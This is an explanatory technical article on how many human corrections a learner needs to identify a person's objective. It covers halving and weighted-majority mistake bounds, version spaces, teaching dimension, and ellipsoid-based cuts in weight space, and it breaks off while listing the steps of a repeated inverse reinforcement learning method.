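# Learning Human Values from Corrections: How Many Corrections a Learner Needs

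## What a correction tells a learner

In learning from corrections, a system infers what a person wants from the changes the person makes to its work. The system proposes something (a route, a list of flats, a paragraph) or starts doing it, the person alters it, and the system revises its estimate of the person's *objective*. The objective is what the person wants, written as a function $r$ that scores outcomes, so that $r(x) > r(y)$ whenever the person would rather have $x$ than $y$. People who work on robots usually call this function a reward, and economists call it a utility function. A *correction* is the person's change, treated as evidence about $r$.

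A robot can obey a correction without learning from it. When someone pushes its arm aside, the robot can give way and then carry on as before. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) note in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that most work on physical corrections treated them this way, changing the robot's path but not its estimate of the objective. The robot learns when it also works out what the push implies about future paths.

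Learning from corrections is part of *value alignment*, the problem of making autonomous systems act in accordance with human values once they are in use. Researchers agree on little beyond that description. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that definitions of alignment varied and were often shallow or missing. They proposed defining it as an ongoing process in which people and machines express abstract values and act on them in varied settings. Learning from corrections belongs to the strand of this literature that treats alignment as coordinating objective functions, and it assumes that there is a function $r$ to find.

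### Why not just ask?

Instead of correcting the system, a person could write the objective down, or answer questions until the system can write it for her. Decision analysts use questions of this kind, asking, for example, whether a home of 30 square metres an hour from the city centre is better than one of 20 square metres five minutes away, all else being equal. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, call this process arduous and point out that without training even professionals give incomplete and inconsistent answers. They attribute the difficulty to most people starting without settled preferences and forming them as they learn what is available.

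Questions can also lead people to state preferences they don't have. Viappiani and colleagues imagine a student who wants an unfurnished place and doesn't care whether it is a studio or an apartment. A search form requires her to pick a type, so she ticks "apartment" because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. The search then steers her away from the place that would have suited her best, an unfurnished studio five minutes from the university. If the tool had shown her a furnished room instead, she could have objected to the furniture.

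There is decent evidence that reacting to examples works better than filling in forms. Viappiani et al. (2006), in *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools*, compared the two in a user study. Criticising examples took slightly more effort but gave almost three times the decision accuracy, which is roughly the share of people who end up with the item they like best.

But people do not correct everything that is wrong with a flawed attempt. In a supervised study by Viappiani and colleagues, 40 volunteers, most of them undergraduates, searched housing offers and then read through all hundred to check whether they had found their favourite. Of those who began with plain critiquing, 45% had found it, compared with 72% of those who began with a version that also displayed a few offers chosen to bring out unstated preferences. The second group also took fewer rounds, about four instead of five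 to six. The groups were small, so the exact gap deserves little weight, but logs from 63 users of the public site show a similar pattern. Those users added an average of 1.46 preferences with the extra offers and 0.64 without, in about three rounds either way. The likely reason is that what the system proposes limits what people think to correct. A shopper who sees only three-kilo laptops, for example, may never think to ask for a light one.

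### Who picks the options

Jeon and colleagues distinguish kinds of feedback by treating each one as a choice and describing the options the person chose from.

In a *comparison*, the system presents two options and the person picks one. The system chooses both options, so it can ask about whatever it is unsure of, and each answer gives it one inequality. In a *demonstration*, the person does the whole task, and the learner assumes that what she did was at least as good as anything else she could have done, so a single demonstration yields many inequalities. But she has to be able to do the task, and nobody lists the alternatives, so the learner must guess what they were and may guess wrong. In a *rating*, the person judges one outcome, chosen by the system, as good or bad. "Bad" means only that the outcome fell short of what she expected, which the learner must also guess.

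A correction lies somewhere between a comparison and a demonstration. The system supplies the starting point and the person supplies the alternative. How much it proves depends on how one reads it, and there are two readings in use:

| Feedback | Options the person chooses from | Who sets the options | What follows if she chooses without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two outcomes on display | The system | $r(\text{chosen}) \ge r(\text{other})$ |
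| Demonstration | Everything she could have done | Nobody; the learner assumes a set | $r(\text{demonstrated}) \ge r(x)$ for every $x$ she could have done |
| Rating | "Good" or "bad" | The system picks the outcome; her expectation is the yardstick | If "good", $r(\text{proposed}) \ge r(\text{expected})$; if "bad", the reverse |
| Correction, weak reading | The proposal and her version of it | The system sets one, she sets the other | $r(\text{corrected}) \ge r(\text{proposed})$ |
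| Correction, strong reading | Every change she could have made to the proposal | The proposal fixes the range; the learner assumes the rest | $r(\text{corrected}) \ge r(x)$ for every $x$ she could have changed it to |

Jeon and colleagues call the weak reading an "improvement" and treat it as essentially a comparison in which the person supplies one of the two options. On the strong reading, a correction is more like a small demonstration.

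Even on the strong reading, a correction is not quite a demonstration, as the paper's running example shows. A robot has to cross a room with a rug in it, and it does not know how the person feels about walking on the rug, getting the rug dirty, or reaching the far side. If she compares two paths that both reach the far side and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot can rule out every candidate objective on which walking on the rug is good, but it learns nothing about whether she wants it to reach the far side. A demonstration does show that she wants this, because she could have walked anywhere and chose to go there. A correction on the strong reading rules out many of the same objectives as the demonstration, but it does not show whether she wants the robot to reach the far side, because every path she could have pushed the robot into ended there. A correction therefore gives no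 information about any part of the proposal that she could not change.

### A set that shrinks

To count how many corrections a learner needs, we first define its *hypothesis space*, the set of candidate objectives it starts with. Each correction contradicts some of the candidates, and the learner drops them, which is called a *cut*. The candidates consistent with every correction so far form the *version space*.

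The name comes from *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977), which addressed a different problem, how a program can learn general rules from positive and negative examples. Mitchell's program kept a representation of all the rules that fitted the examples so far, eliminated those that conflicted with new examples, and never had to backtrack. Mitchell discussed the method's use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy.

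A learner that keeps every correction, not just the latest, can find options it would otherwise miss. Suppose the student wants a cheap, unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university. A tool that keeps only her latest correction starts by offering the cheapest room. She objects that it is furnished, so the tool finds an unfurnished apartment 14 minutes away. She says that is too far, so it finds one seven minutes away for 800 francs. She says that is too expensive, so it goes back to the apartment 14 minutes away. Viappiani and colleagues use this case to show how such a search gets stuck in a loop and never reaches the 600-franc studio. A tool that keeps both "unfurnished" and "within ten minutes" reaches the studio in two steps.

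Mitchell's program took examples as they came. The learner in *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) uses *equivalence queries*. It proposes a complete hypothesis, and the teacher either says yes or returns a counterexample, a case on which the hypothesis and the truth disagree. This is much closer to correction, because the learner commits to a hypothesis before the teacher responds. In Angluin's example, a learner is trying to work out which poker hands beat which. It proposes that the first hand wins whenever it has two or three cards of equal value. The teacher says no and gives a counterexample in which the first hand has a pair of twos and loses to a pair of jacks.

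A counterexample serves the same purpose as a correction. A "yes" is harder to obtain, because the teacher must check the entire hypothesis. Angluin doubted that one could reasonably expect this of a human expert, and suggested testing the hypothesis on randomly drawn cases instead. *Structural query-by-committee* (Dasgupta and Tosh, 2018) describes another approach, in which the learner shows the expert a small piece of its current answer and the expert either accepts the piece or corrects some part of it. If the task is to sort animals into groups, the learner might show {zebra, giraffe, dolphin} and {whale, seal}, and the expert need only say that dolphin and whale belong together. This is far less work than sorting the whole zoo or, in another of the paper's examples, drawing the full parse tree of a sentence. The method requires that the whole answer be right exactly when every small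 piece of it is right. Accepting one piece gives the learner much less information than Angluin's "yes", because a wrong hypothesis can still get many individual pieces right.

Eliminating hypotheses is safe only if the true one is in the set to begin with, an assumption called *realizability*. Angluin makes this assumption by supposing that the learner's description language contains at least one expression for the target. For corrections, realizability means that the person's true objective is in the hypothesis space.

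### Six candidates and a train

For example, a travel assistant starts with the information that its user cares about cost, time and carbon, and the assumption that she ranks them in strict priority. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2008) describe this kind of ranking, called a lexicographic ordering, in which she compares two options on the most important property and looks at the next only if they tie. It is appealing partly because numerical weights are hard to get from people. Three properties allow six orders, which make up the hypothesis space.

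The assistant books a flight that costs 80 euros, takes 2 hours and emits 200 kg of carbon dioxide. The user changes it to a train that costs 90 euros, takes 5 hours and emits 20 kg.

On the weak reading, the assistant has learned that the train is at least as good as the flight. Both orders that put cost first rank the flight higher, because it is ten euros cheaper and under a strict priority that difference is enough. Both orders that put time first also rank the flight higher. The correction rules out all four, leaving the two that put carbon first, with cost and time in either order.

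To separate those two orders, the assistant needs options that tie on carbon, because both orders favor a cleaner trip over a dirtier one. For the next journey, it asks her to compare two trains that each emit 15 kg. One costs 60 euros and takes 8 hours, and the other costs 130 euros and takes 4 hours. She picks the faster one. After one correction and one comparison, the version space holds a single order (carbon, time, cost).

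With the right timetable, the strong reading would have needed fewer corrections. Suppose the screen on which she made her correction had also listed a train at 70 euros, 7 hours and the same 20 kg. A user who ranks cost above time would have picked that train. She didn't, so if she chose the best option on the screen, her one correction is enough to identify the order of her priorities. If she never scrolled down far enough to see the train, the assistant has no basis for that conclusion.

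The example assumes that the user noticed the booking was wrong, that the train was better by her own priorities and not chosen by mistake, and that those priorities were the same on both journeys. It also assumes that she ranked them in one of the six strict orders. That is a strong assumption, because someone who would give up ten euros and three hours to save 180 kg, but would not give up 400 euros, has no strict order and makes exactly the same correction. Any of these assumptions can fail. Jeon and colleagues relax the assumption that the user chose a real improvement by treating a poor choice as improbable instead of impossible, so a contradicted candidate order loses weight but is not ruled out.

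While the assumptions hold, three quantities determine how many corrections a learner needs. One is the size of the starting set, which grows quickly with the number of properties. Four properties allow 24 strict orders, and ten allow more than 3.6 million. Dasgupta and Tosh point out that the number of "these two belong together" constraints needed to identify a grouping of $n$ items grows at least in proportion to $n$. They think this is too many to ask of anyone when $n$ is large, so their learner starts with a prior that favours some groupings over others.

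The number of corrections needed also depends on the share of the set that each correction removes, which depends heavily on what the system proposed. Four of the six orders ranked the flight above the train, so changing the flight to the train removed those four. If the assistant had booked the train and a different user had changed it to the flight, the correction would have removed only the two carbon-first orders. If the replacement is cheaper, faster and cleaner than the booking, every order ranks it higher and the correction removes none. A learner that always proposes the option most of its candidates rank highest rules out at least half of them with each correction, so the number of corrections needed can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the size of the set.

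Finally, the number of corrections depends on the precision required. After the first correction the assistant had two orders left, and under either one it books the same ticket whenever one option is cleaner than all the others. If ties on carbon are rare on this user's journeys, the assistant could have skipped the comparison, picked either order, and almost never needed correcting again. *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (Bhatia, 2018) quantifies this for a teacher who returns counterexamples at random. The learner may stop once its hypothesis is wrong on less than a share $\epsilon$ of cases, weighted by how often each case comes up. The upper limit on the expected number of counterexamples grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, so halving the error the user will tolerate doubles that limit.

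## Counting corrections when the candidates are finite

Suppose the learner starts with $N$ candidate objectives, one of which is the person's own. Each task offers several options, and each candidate ranks exactly one of them first. On each task, the learner proposes the option that the largest number of remaining candidates rank first. If the person replaces the proposal with the option she thinks best, the learner drops every candidate that ranks a different option first.

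At most half of the candidates survive. Those that favour her replacement can't outnumber those that favoured the proposal, because the proposal had the highest count, and no candidate belongs to both groups. After $M$ corrections the version space therefore holds at most $N/2^M$ candidates. It always holds at least one, because a truthful correction never contradicts the person's true objective. So

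$$1 \le \frac{N}{2^M}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad M \le \log_2 N.$$

This is a *mistake bound*, an upper limit on how many times the learner errs over any sequence of tasks. The usual reference for such bounds is Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988), which deals with learners that must respond to each example as it arrives. The rule itself, the halving algorithm, is older, and Bhatia also credits Barzdin and Freivald (1972).

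For the travel assistant's six priority orders, the limit is two corrections. For a million candidates it is 19, and for the 3.6 million orders of ten properties it is 21. Doubling the number of candidates adds only one correction to the limit. The limit holds for any number of tasks, no matter who chooses them, but the corrections can come at any point. An assistant can book a hundred trips without being corrected and get the next one wrong, because that is the first trip for which its remaining candidates lead to different bookings.

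### Why no rule can promise fewer

If the person can reply in $b$ distinguishable ways, $m$ replies can produce at most $b^m$ different records. A learner that must find the right candidate, whichever of the $N$ it is, needs a different record for each candidate, and therefore at least $\log_b N$ replies. Telling a million candidates apart with yes-or-no replies takes at least 20 replies, because 19 can produce only 524,288 records. If each reply names one of ten options, six replies could be enough.

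This limit counts every reply, including "yes, that's fine", so the number of corrections can be far smaller. For example, a learner might have a million candidate objectives. In each one, the user wants the train on every route except one, where she wants to fly, and that route is different for each candidate. The learner books trains until she changes one to a flight, which identifies her objective exactly. She makes one correction, though perhaps only after hundreds of thousands of trips.

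Other sets of candidates do force as many mistakes as the halving bound allows. A proof in *Online Learning, Mistake Bounds, Perceptron Algorithm*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, starts from $d$ yes-or-no tasks on which every combination of answers agrees with some candidate. An adversary waits for the learner's answer to each task and then declares the opposite one correct. Some candidate always fits the adversary's answers so far, so the learner errs $d$ times. If the set consists of exactly the $2^d$ combinations, then $d = \log_2 N$, which equals the halving bound. Even a learner that guesses at random errs $d/2$ times on average if the adversary picks the answers at random. A learner that knows only the number of candidates therefore can't guarantee that it will need fewer than $\log_2 N$ corrections, rounded down.

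### What the replacement reveals

The halving argument holds only if the person replaces the proposal with the best option. People often do less, and may only reject the proposal.

If the learner is told only "wrong", it can rule out only the candidates that rank its proposal first. With $k$ options, the most popular one is the favourite of at least $1/k$ of the remaining candidates, so a learner that proposes it removes at least that share with each rejection. With two options, "wrong" is as informative as being told the right option, because only one other option remains. With ten options, the limit for a million candidates rises from 19 corrections to 131. If there are as many options as candidates, and each option is the favourite of one candidate, each rejection removes only one candidate and the learner may be told "wrong" $N-1$ times.

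It might seem that a better answer would help much more than a bare "wrong", but it need not. The following counterexample is an original derivation, not a result from the literature. Take three options and three candidates, which rank them as follows:

- $a$, then $b$, then $c$
- $b$, then $c$, then $a$
- $c$, then $a$, then $b$

If the learner proposes $a$, the person can change it to $c$. Two of the three candidates rank $c$ above $a$, so the correction removes only the candidate that puts $a$ first. Similarly, she can change $b$ to $a$ or $c$ to $b$, and each change removes just one candidate. The two that remain still disagree, so she can correct the learner a second time. The halving bound would have allowed only one correction, since $\log_2 3$ is about 1.6. A correction is sure to remove half the candidates only if the person changes the proposal to the best answer rather than just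 a better one.

The gap grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a dial has $N$ positions and there are $N$ candidates, each ranking a different position first and the others in clockwise order after it. If a person turns the dial one notch anticlockwise, the new setting is better according to every candidate except the one that ranks the old setting first. She can make $N-1$ such corrections in a row, each a real improvement, when a single turn straight to her favourite position would have been enough.

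The table compares the three kinds of reply for a million candidates and ten options per task. Its last column covers six separate dials with ten positions each, which also give a million candidates.

| What the person reveals | Smallest share removed, $k$ options | General limit, a million candidates and ten options | Most corrections with six dials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "wrong" | $1/k$ | 131 | 54 |
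| A better answer | $1/k$ | 131 | 54 |
| The best answer | $1/2$ | 19 | 6 |

### When many answers would do

Most writing and programming tasks have no single best answer. Many programs would pass the same tests, so when a person supplies one of them, the learner's own program was not necessarily wrong.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study this situation. Each candidate objective marks every possible answer to a question as correct or incorrect, and may mark many as correct. In each round, the learner answers a question and then sees one correct answer from the person. Nobody tells it whether its own answer was also correct.

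The obvious rule is to give the answer that most surviving candidates accept, then drop every candidate that rejects the person's answer. Joshi and colleagues prove that this rule can err about $N/2$ times with $N$ candidates. Suppose there are a thousand candidates, and on the first task all of them except the true objective accept answer A, while all except two false ones accept answer B. Answer A has one more supporter, so the learner gives it and errs. The person then shows B, and the learner drops only the two candidates that reject it. The same thing can happen on each later task with two other false candidates, for a total of 499 mistakes.

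The trouble is that the true objective rejected the learner's answer every time and gained nothing from it. The paper's remedy is to give each candidate a weight, starting at 1, and to choose the answer whose supporters have the greatest total weight. After seeing the person's answer, the learner updates each candidate's weight:

- to zero if the candidate rejects the person's answer
- to twice its value if the candidate accepts the person's answer but rejects the learner's
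- not at all if the candidate accepts both

The proof tracks the candidates' total weight. In a given round, let $a$ be the weight of the candidates that accept only the person's answer, $c$ the weight of those that accept only the learner's, and $b$ the weight of those that accept both. The learner chose the answer accepted by the greatest total weight of candidates, so $b + c \ge a + b$, and hence $c \ge a$. The update leaves a total of $2a + b$, which is at most $a + b + c$, so the total never exceeds its starting value, $N$. The true objective accepts everything the person shows, so its weight never drops to zero, and it doubles whenever the learner errs. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$. This can't exceed the total, so $2^M \le N$ and $M \le \log_2 N$.

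In the example with a thousand candidates, the true objective has a weight of 4 after two mistakes, which is enough to make the learner choose answer B from then on. The learner makes at most two mistakes, compared with 499 for simple elimination.

These are mistakes, though, not corrections, because the person has to supply an answer in every round, whether or not the learner needed it. The paper also gives a formula for how many demonstrations guarantee a given accuracy on new questions drawn from the same source. For a million candidates, the formula gives roughly 2,700 demonstrations for at most 10% errors with 95% confidence, provided every demonstration is correct.

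If she speaks up when, and only when, the learner is wrong, the obvious rule works again. After a correction, the learner can drop the candidates that accept its own answer as well as those that reject hers. Whichever acceptable replacement she gives, the remaining candidates have weight $a$ (counting each survivor as 1), which is at most half the set because $c \ge a$. A person on the dial who settles for one notch of improvement is different, because she may stop at a position that still falls short of what she wants.

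A learner of this kind can behave well without ever finding out what the person wants. In one of the paper's examples, one candidate accepts only the answer 0 and the other accepts both 0 and 1. The person wants 0 and always shows 0. Her answers never contradict the second candidate, however many she gives. A learner that picks any candidate consistent with the evidence may therefore answer 1, which is how fitting the most likely model can fail. The weighted rule answers 0, which both candidates accept.

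Showing the person several answers also lowers the limit on mistakes. If the learner offers $k$ answers and errs only when all of them are wrong, Joshi and colleagues prove a limit of $\log_{k+1} N$ mistakes and show that in general no learner can do better. For a million candidates, offering three answers at a time lowers the limit from 19 to 9, but gives the person more to read.

The logarithm of the number of candidates can still be very large. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating every possible setting of a neural network that scores answers as a candidate. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates is 32 times the number of parameters, so the limit for a network with a billion parameters is 32 billion mistakes. The network may make fewer mistakes than that, but a limit this high gives no useful assurance.

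### Few mistakes, but possibly late ones

Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, apply the weighting rule to a simplified model of text generation, in which a language is an infinite set of valid strings. The learner has a list of possible languages. In each round it must produce a string that the other player hasn't yet shown, and then it sees a new string from the true language. Kleinberg and colleagues study how many mistakes the learner makes in total, whereas earlier work on this model focused on when it makes its last one.

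A learner can make its last mistake very late even if it makes few mistakes. If two languages share exactly a million strings, the other player can show those first, and a sensible learner also sticks to them while any are left. When they run out, the learner has to guess which language is the true one. If it guesses wrong, that is its only mistake, though it may come after a million rounds.

For a finite list of $N$ languages, the paper proves that the weighting rule makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, rounded down, and that no method can guarantee an earlier last mistake. It also proves that for every $N$ some list forces that many mistakes. The proof labels each language with a string of bits. Every string the learner produces commits it to at most one value of the next bit, and the other player then reveals a string that belongs only to languages with the opposite value.

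The paper also covers infinite lists, where $\log_2 N$ gives no finite bound. The $i$-th candidate starts with weight $1/i^2$, so earlier candidates have more weight, and the learner considers more of the list as it goes. If the $i$-th language is the true one, the learner makes at most $3\log_2 i + \log_2(\pi^2/6)$ mistakes, which is 60 for the millionth language. The same method works for an infinite list of objectives in the setting of Joshi and colleagues. The set of candidates can therefore be infinite as long as someone can put the plausible ones near the front.

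On infinite lists, however, making few mistakes conflicts with converging early. Earlier methods settle quickly on languages near the front of the list, but Kleinberg and colleagues construct a list on which any method with that kind of speed must make a number of mistakes proportional to $i$. For someone correcting an assistant, a low total may be worth having even if the last correction comes years in, but it is much less reassuring where a single late mistake would do great harm.

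### Fixing one part of a larger answer

So far the person has replaced the whole answer. When the answer is a long document or a tree with hundreds of branches, she's more likely to fix one thing and leave the rest. Dasgupta and Tosh's learner, which shows an expert small pieces of a grouping, relies on such partial corrections.

Dasgupta and Luby (2017), in *Learning from partial correction*, work out how much such feedback guarantees. In their example, a program is learning a family tree of species. It picks six species at random and shows a biologist how its current tree arranges them. She either accepts the arrangement or corrects one group of three. Six species contain 20 groups of three, so each arrangement has $c = 20$ parts she might correct.

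The usual theory of learning from examples assumes that the examples come independently from a fixed source. These corrections break that assumption because the biologist corrects only parts that the program got wrong, so each correction depends on the program's current hypothesis. When several parts are wrong, she corrects whichever she likes, so her habits also affect which corrections the program receives.

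The expert's choice of which error to correct can slow learning a great deal. Suppose the program must find the cut-off above which items count as "large". The true cut-off is 0, and the program starts by assuming 1. Each snapshot shows the same $c$ evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. An expert who always fixes the most glaring error corrects the highest value with a wrong label, which moves the cut-off down by only one step, so she needs $c/2$ rounds to halve the error. An expert who corrects the lowest wrong value finishes in one round.

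Dasgupta and Luby nevertheless prove a limit that holds for every way of choosing, even a hostile one. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of snapshots on which the learner may still be wrong, and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. A learner that always uses some candidate consistent with all the feedback will reach a good enough one within

$$2c\left(\frac{2}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{N}{\delta} + 1\right)$$

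snapshots. The reason is that an expert can't steer around an error forever. If she keeps fixing the same part, the learner soon discards all the candidates that are wrong there, and then she has to fix a different part or accept the snapshot. Acceptance confirms all $c$ parts at once. In the worst case she clears the parts one at a time, which is where the factor $c$ comes from.

For a million candidates, 20 parts, 10% error and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 13,500 snapshots. This is much more than 19, but the 13,500 include every snapshot that the expert accepts, and the learner may use any consistent candidate instead of the one that would split the set best. The paper also describes cases in which such a learner does need a number of snapshots proportional to $c/\epsilon$, so the limit isn't just a weakness of the proof.

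A variant of the method keeps each candidate for a fixed number of snapshots, even after a correction contradicts it. This variant needs up to twice as many snapshots, but it changes its current tree at most $4c$ times, or 80 times in this example. It would suit a program that is slow to recompute the whole tree.

### Hostile, random and helpful correctors

The number of corrections a learner needs also depends on who picks them. To isolate this factor, suppose a shop has a million items and there are a million candidates, one for each item, under which the customer wants only that item. As with Angluin's equivalence queries, the learner proposes a complete theory of what the customer wants, and she replies with a counterexample.

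If the learner has to propose one of its candidates, a hostile corrector can rule out only that candidate each time. When the learner proposes "you want item 17", she replies "not item 17", which is true, and she can do this 999,999 times. A random corrector picks between "not item 17" and the item she wants. If every item is equally likely to come up, half her replies name the item she wants, and the learner needs about two corrections on average. A helpful corrector names the right item in her first correction.

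Bhatia proves a general upper limit on the expected number of corrections when the corrector picks counterexamples at random. The learner takes a majority vote of the remaining candidates on every item, then proposes the candidate that agrees with the vote most often. At least half the time, the counterexample is an item on which the true candidate disagrees with the majority, because otherwise the true candidate would agree with the vote more often than the proposed one. Each such counterexample removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so a correction removes at least a quarter on average. The expected number of corrections is therefore at most $\log_{4/3} N$, or about 48 for a million candidates.

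Much of the hostile corrector's power in the shop came from the restriction on the learner. If the learner can propose the majority vote, its first proposal is "you want nothing", because she wants any given item under only one of the million candidates. This proposal is wrong only about the item she does want, so even a hostile corrector has to name that item.

The *teaching dimension* measures how many corrections a helpful corrector needs. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the smallest number of examples that rules out every candidate except the target. Research on machine teaching studies how a teacher who already knows the answer should choose examples for a learner. In the shop, the teaching dimension is 1. But suppose we add a candidate on which the customer wants nothing, and this candidate is the true one.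 Even the most helpful teacher then needs a million examples to prove it, because each example rules out only one item. A learner that starts with "you want nothing" needs no corrections at all, so proving what someone wants can take far more examples than acting on it.

| Corrector | What the learner may propose | General limit for $N$ candidates | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Any theory | $\log_2 N$ | 1 |
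| Hostile | Only a candidate | $N-1$ | 999,999 |
| Random | Only a candidate | $\log_{4/3} N$ on average | About 2 on average |
| Helpful | Any candidate that fits the examples | The teaching dimension, at most $N-1$ | 1 |

Chen and colleagues prove that watching what the learner currently believes doesn't help a teacher if the learner may jump to any consistent candidate, or follows one fixed order of preference among them. It can help a lot if the learner prefers small changes to its current guess, because the teacher can then lead it step by step. The paper's experiments support the idea that human learners make small changes, but the participants were only learners, so the results don't show much about how well people teach machines.

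In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study helpful teaching in a setting closer to robotics. Their objectives are weighted sums of features. Because the weights can vary continuously, they measure the size of the region of weights still possible instead of counting candidates. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations shrank this region most because each one supplies many constraints. Comparisons came second, ahead of corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons shrank the region most and corrections came second. A correction has to start where the robot's own path started, whereas a comparison can use any two paths.

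The paper also proves that unlimited feedback in one setting can leave the objective ambiguous if all the paths there are alike in some respect that matters elsewhere. Its teaching method therefore chooses the settings before the feedback. In simulated grid worlds that shared one objective, corrections chosen this way came from about seven layouts on average, and the learned objective led to near-zero loss on unseen layouts. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse. But the simulated teacher knew the exact weights in the true objective, and a person who could write those down would have little need to teach by correction.

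A real person may not resemble any of these correctors. Dasgupta and Luby describe fixing the biggest mistake as a natural tendency, but in their cut-off example doing so is the least informative choice. None of these papers measures how people choose what to correct. The worst-case results hold however a person chooses among true replies, but the results for random correctors would fail for someone who kept correcting the same sort of error.

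A proof about hostile correctors doesn't cover ordinary people, because ordinary people make mistakes and the hostile corrector in these theorems never says anything false. She always picks the least useful true correction, so the learner never discards her real objective. A well-meaning person who is tired may once change a good proposal into a worse one, and that single mistake can make the learner discard the objective she actually has.

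## Corrections as cuts through a space of weights

The travel assistant's six strict orders leave out a user who trades one property against another. The usual way to write such an objective is as a weighted sum of $d$ *features*:

$$r(x) = w_1\phi_1(x) + w_2\phi_2(x) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

Each feature $\phi_i$ measures one property of an outcome, such as its price, and the weight $w_i$ is how much that property matters to her. The learner can compute the features but doesn't know the weights. Every candidate objective is now a point in $d$-dimensional space, and the size of the version space is its volume (or its area, for two weights).

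Suppose a person changes $x$ to $y$, and let $v = \phi(y) - \phi(x)$. On the weak reading, her correction means that $w \cdot v \ge 0$. The points where $w \cdot v = 0$ form a line if there are two weights, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane if there are more. The correction removes every candidate on the side where $w \cdot v < 0$.

Doubling all the weights changes no decision, so the travel assistant can fix the weight of a euro at 1 and express everything else in euros. That leaves two unknowns: $a$, what the user would pay to save an hour, and $b$, what she would pay to avoid a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The assistant booked a flight (80 euros, 2 hours, 200 kg) and she changed it to a train (90 euros, 5 hours, 20 kg). Counting everything in euros, the train must cost her no more than the flight:

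$$90 + 5a + 20b \le 80 + 2a + 200b, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad b \ge \frac{10 + 3a}{180}.$$

If an hour is worth 20 euros to her, a kilogram is worth at least 39 cents. Suppose the train later costs 480 euros, the assistant books it anyway, and she changes it to the flight. This gives $b \le (400 + 3a)/180$, or at most 2.56 euros per kilogram if an hour is still worth 20 euros. Together, the two corrections confine the weights to a strip between two parallel lines.

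### Acting from the middle

To propose an option, the learner must pick one point $c$ and treat it as the true weights. It proposes the option that scores highest under $c$, so no replacement can score higher under $c$. If the person prefers a replacement, $c$ must lie on the dividing plane or on the side that the correction removes.

The plane may remove only a small part of the version space when $c$ is close to an edge, but when $c$ is near the middle, any plane that removes it also removes a substantial part of the space, whatever the person chose to correct.

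Acting on a central point of the region may lower the average number of corrections less than one would expect. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, ran 50 simulations of a task with two unknown weights. A learner that acted on a central point needed 11.76 corrections on average, and one that acted on a random point of the region needed 11.88. The number varied more for the random point, with a standard deviation of 3.50 against 2.14 for the central point. The main reason to act on a central point is to protect against unlucky or unhelpful corrections, which a mistake bound has to cover.

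There are several ways to define the centre, and they differ in how much they guarantee and how hard they are to compute.

The *centroid* is the region's balance point. In two dimensions, a line through it removes at least 4/9 of the area. In any number of dimensions, a plane through it removes at least $1/e$ of the volume, or about 37%, by Grünbaum's inequality. But as Xie and colleagues point out, computing the centroid of such a region can be #P-hard, so nobody expects a fast exact method to exist. Learners can estimate it by sampling points from the region, but they may need many samples.

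The *ellipsoid method* avoids this by not tracking the region's exact shape. As Räcke describes in *The Ellipsoid Algorithm*, the learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains every combination of weights still possible, cuts it through the centre, draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half it keeps, and repeats. A short formula gives each new ellipsoid. However, the new ellipsoid also includes combinations that earlier cuts had ruled out, so progress slows as the number of weights grows.

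A third option is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. Finding it is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves efficiently. Khachiyan (1990) proved in *An Inequality for the Volume of Inscribed Ellipsoids* that after any cut through this centre, the largest ellipsoid inside the remaining region has at most about 0.844 times the volume of the previous one, regardless of the number of dimensions.

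| Point the learner acts on | What shrinks | Most that can remain, 2 weights | Most that can remain, 10 weights | Work per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | The version space | 56% | 61% | Impractical to do exactly; sampling gives an estimate |
| Centre of an enclosing ellipsoid | The enclosing ellipsoid | 85% | 96% | A short formula |
| Centre of the largest ellipsoid inside | The inner ellipsoid | 84% | 84% | A convex optimisation problem |

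The percentages refer to different volumes, so comparing the methods fairly means asking how many corrections each one allows on the same problem.

### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring someone's reward function from her behaviour. One task is never enough, because infinitely many reward functions would lead to the same behaviour in it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) therefore studies a machine that acts for the same person in one task after another, and asks how often it will surprise her by doing badly.

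They split the objective into two parts. One part, $w^*$, belongs to the person and stays the same in every task. It includes her health, finances and moral principles, among other things. The other part, $R$, belongs to the task, and the learner knows it. In their example of an automated car, $R$ might reward successful parallel parking, while $w^*$ includes courtesy to other drivers. A car that optimized only $R$ might park well but leave the cars next to it no room to get out.

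In each task the learner proposes a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation. Amin and colleagues describe a policy by the share of time it leads the machine to spend in each state, with later moments counting for less. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of these shares, so choosing a policy means choosing a vector of shares $x$ that makes $(w^* + R) \cdot x$ large. The limit on mistakes depends only on $d$, the number of weights, even when the number of possible policies is huge.

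The method works as follows:

1. Start with the smallest ellipsoid around the box in which every weight lies between $-1$ and $1$.
2. In each task, take the ellipsoid's centre $c$ and propose the option that scores highest under $c + R$.
3. If the proposal falls short of the best option by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, the person is satisfied and the learner changes nothing.
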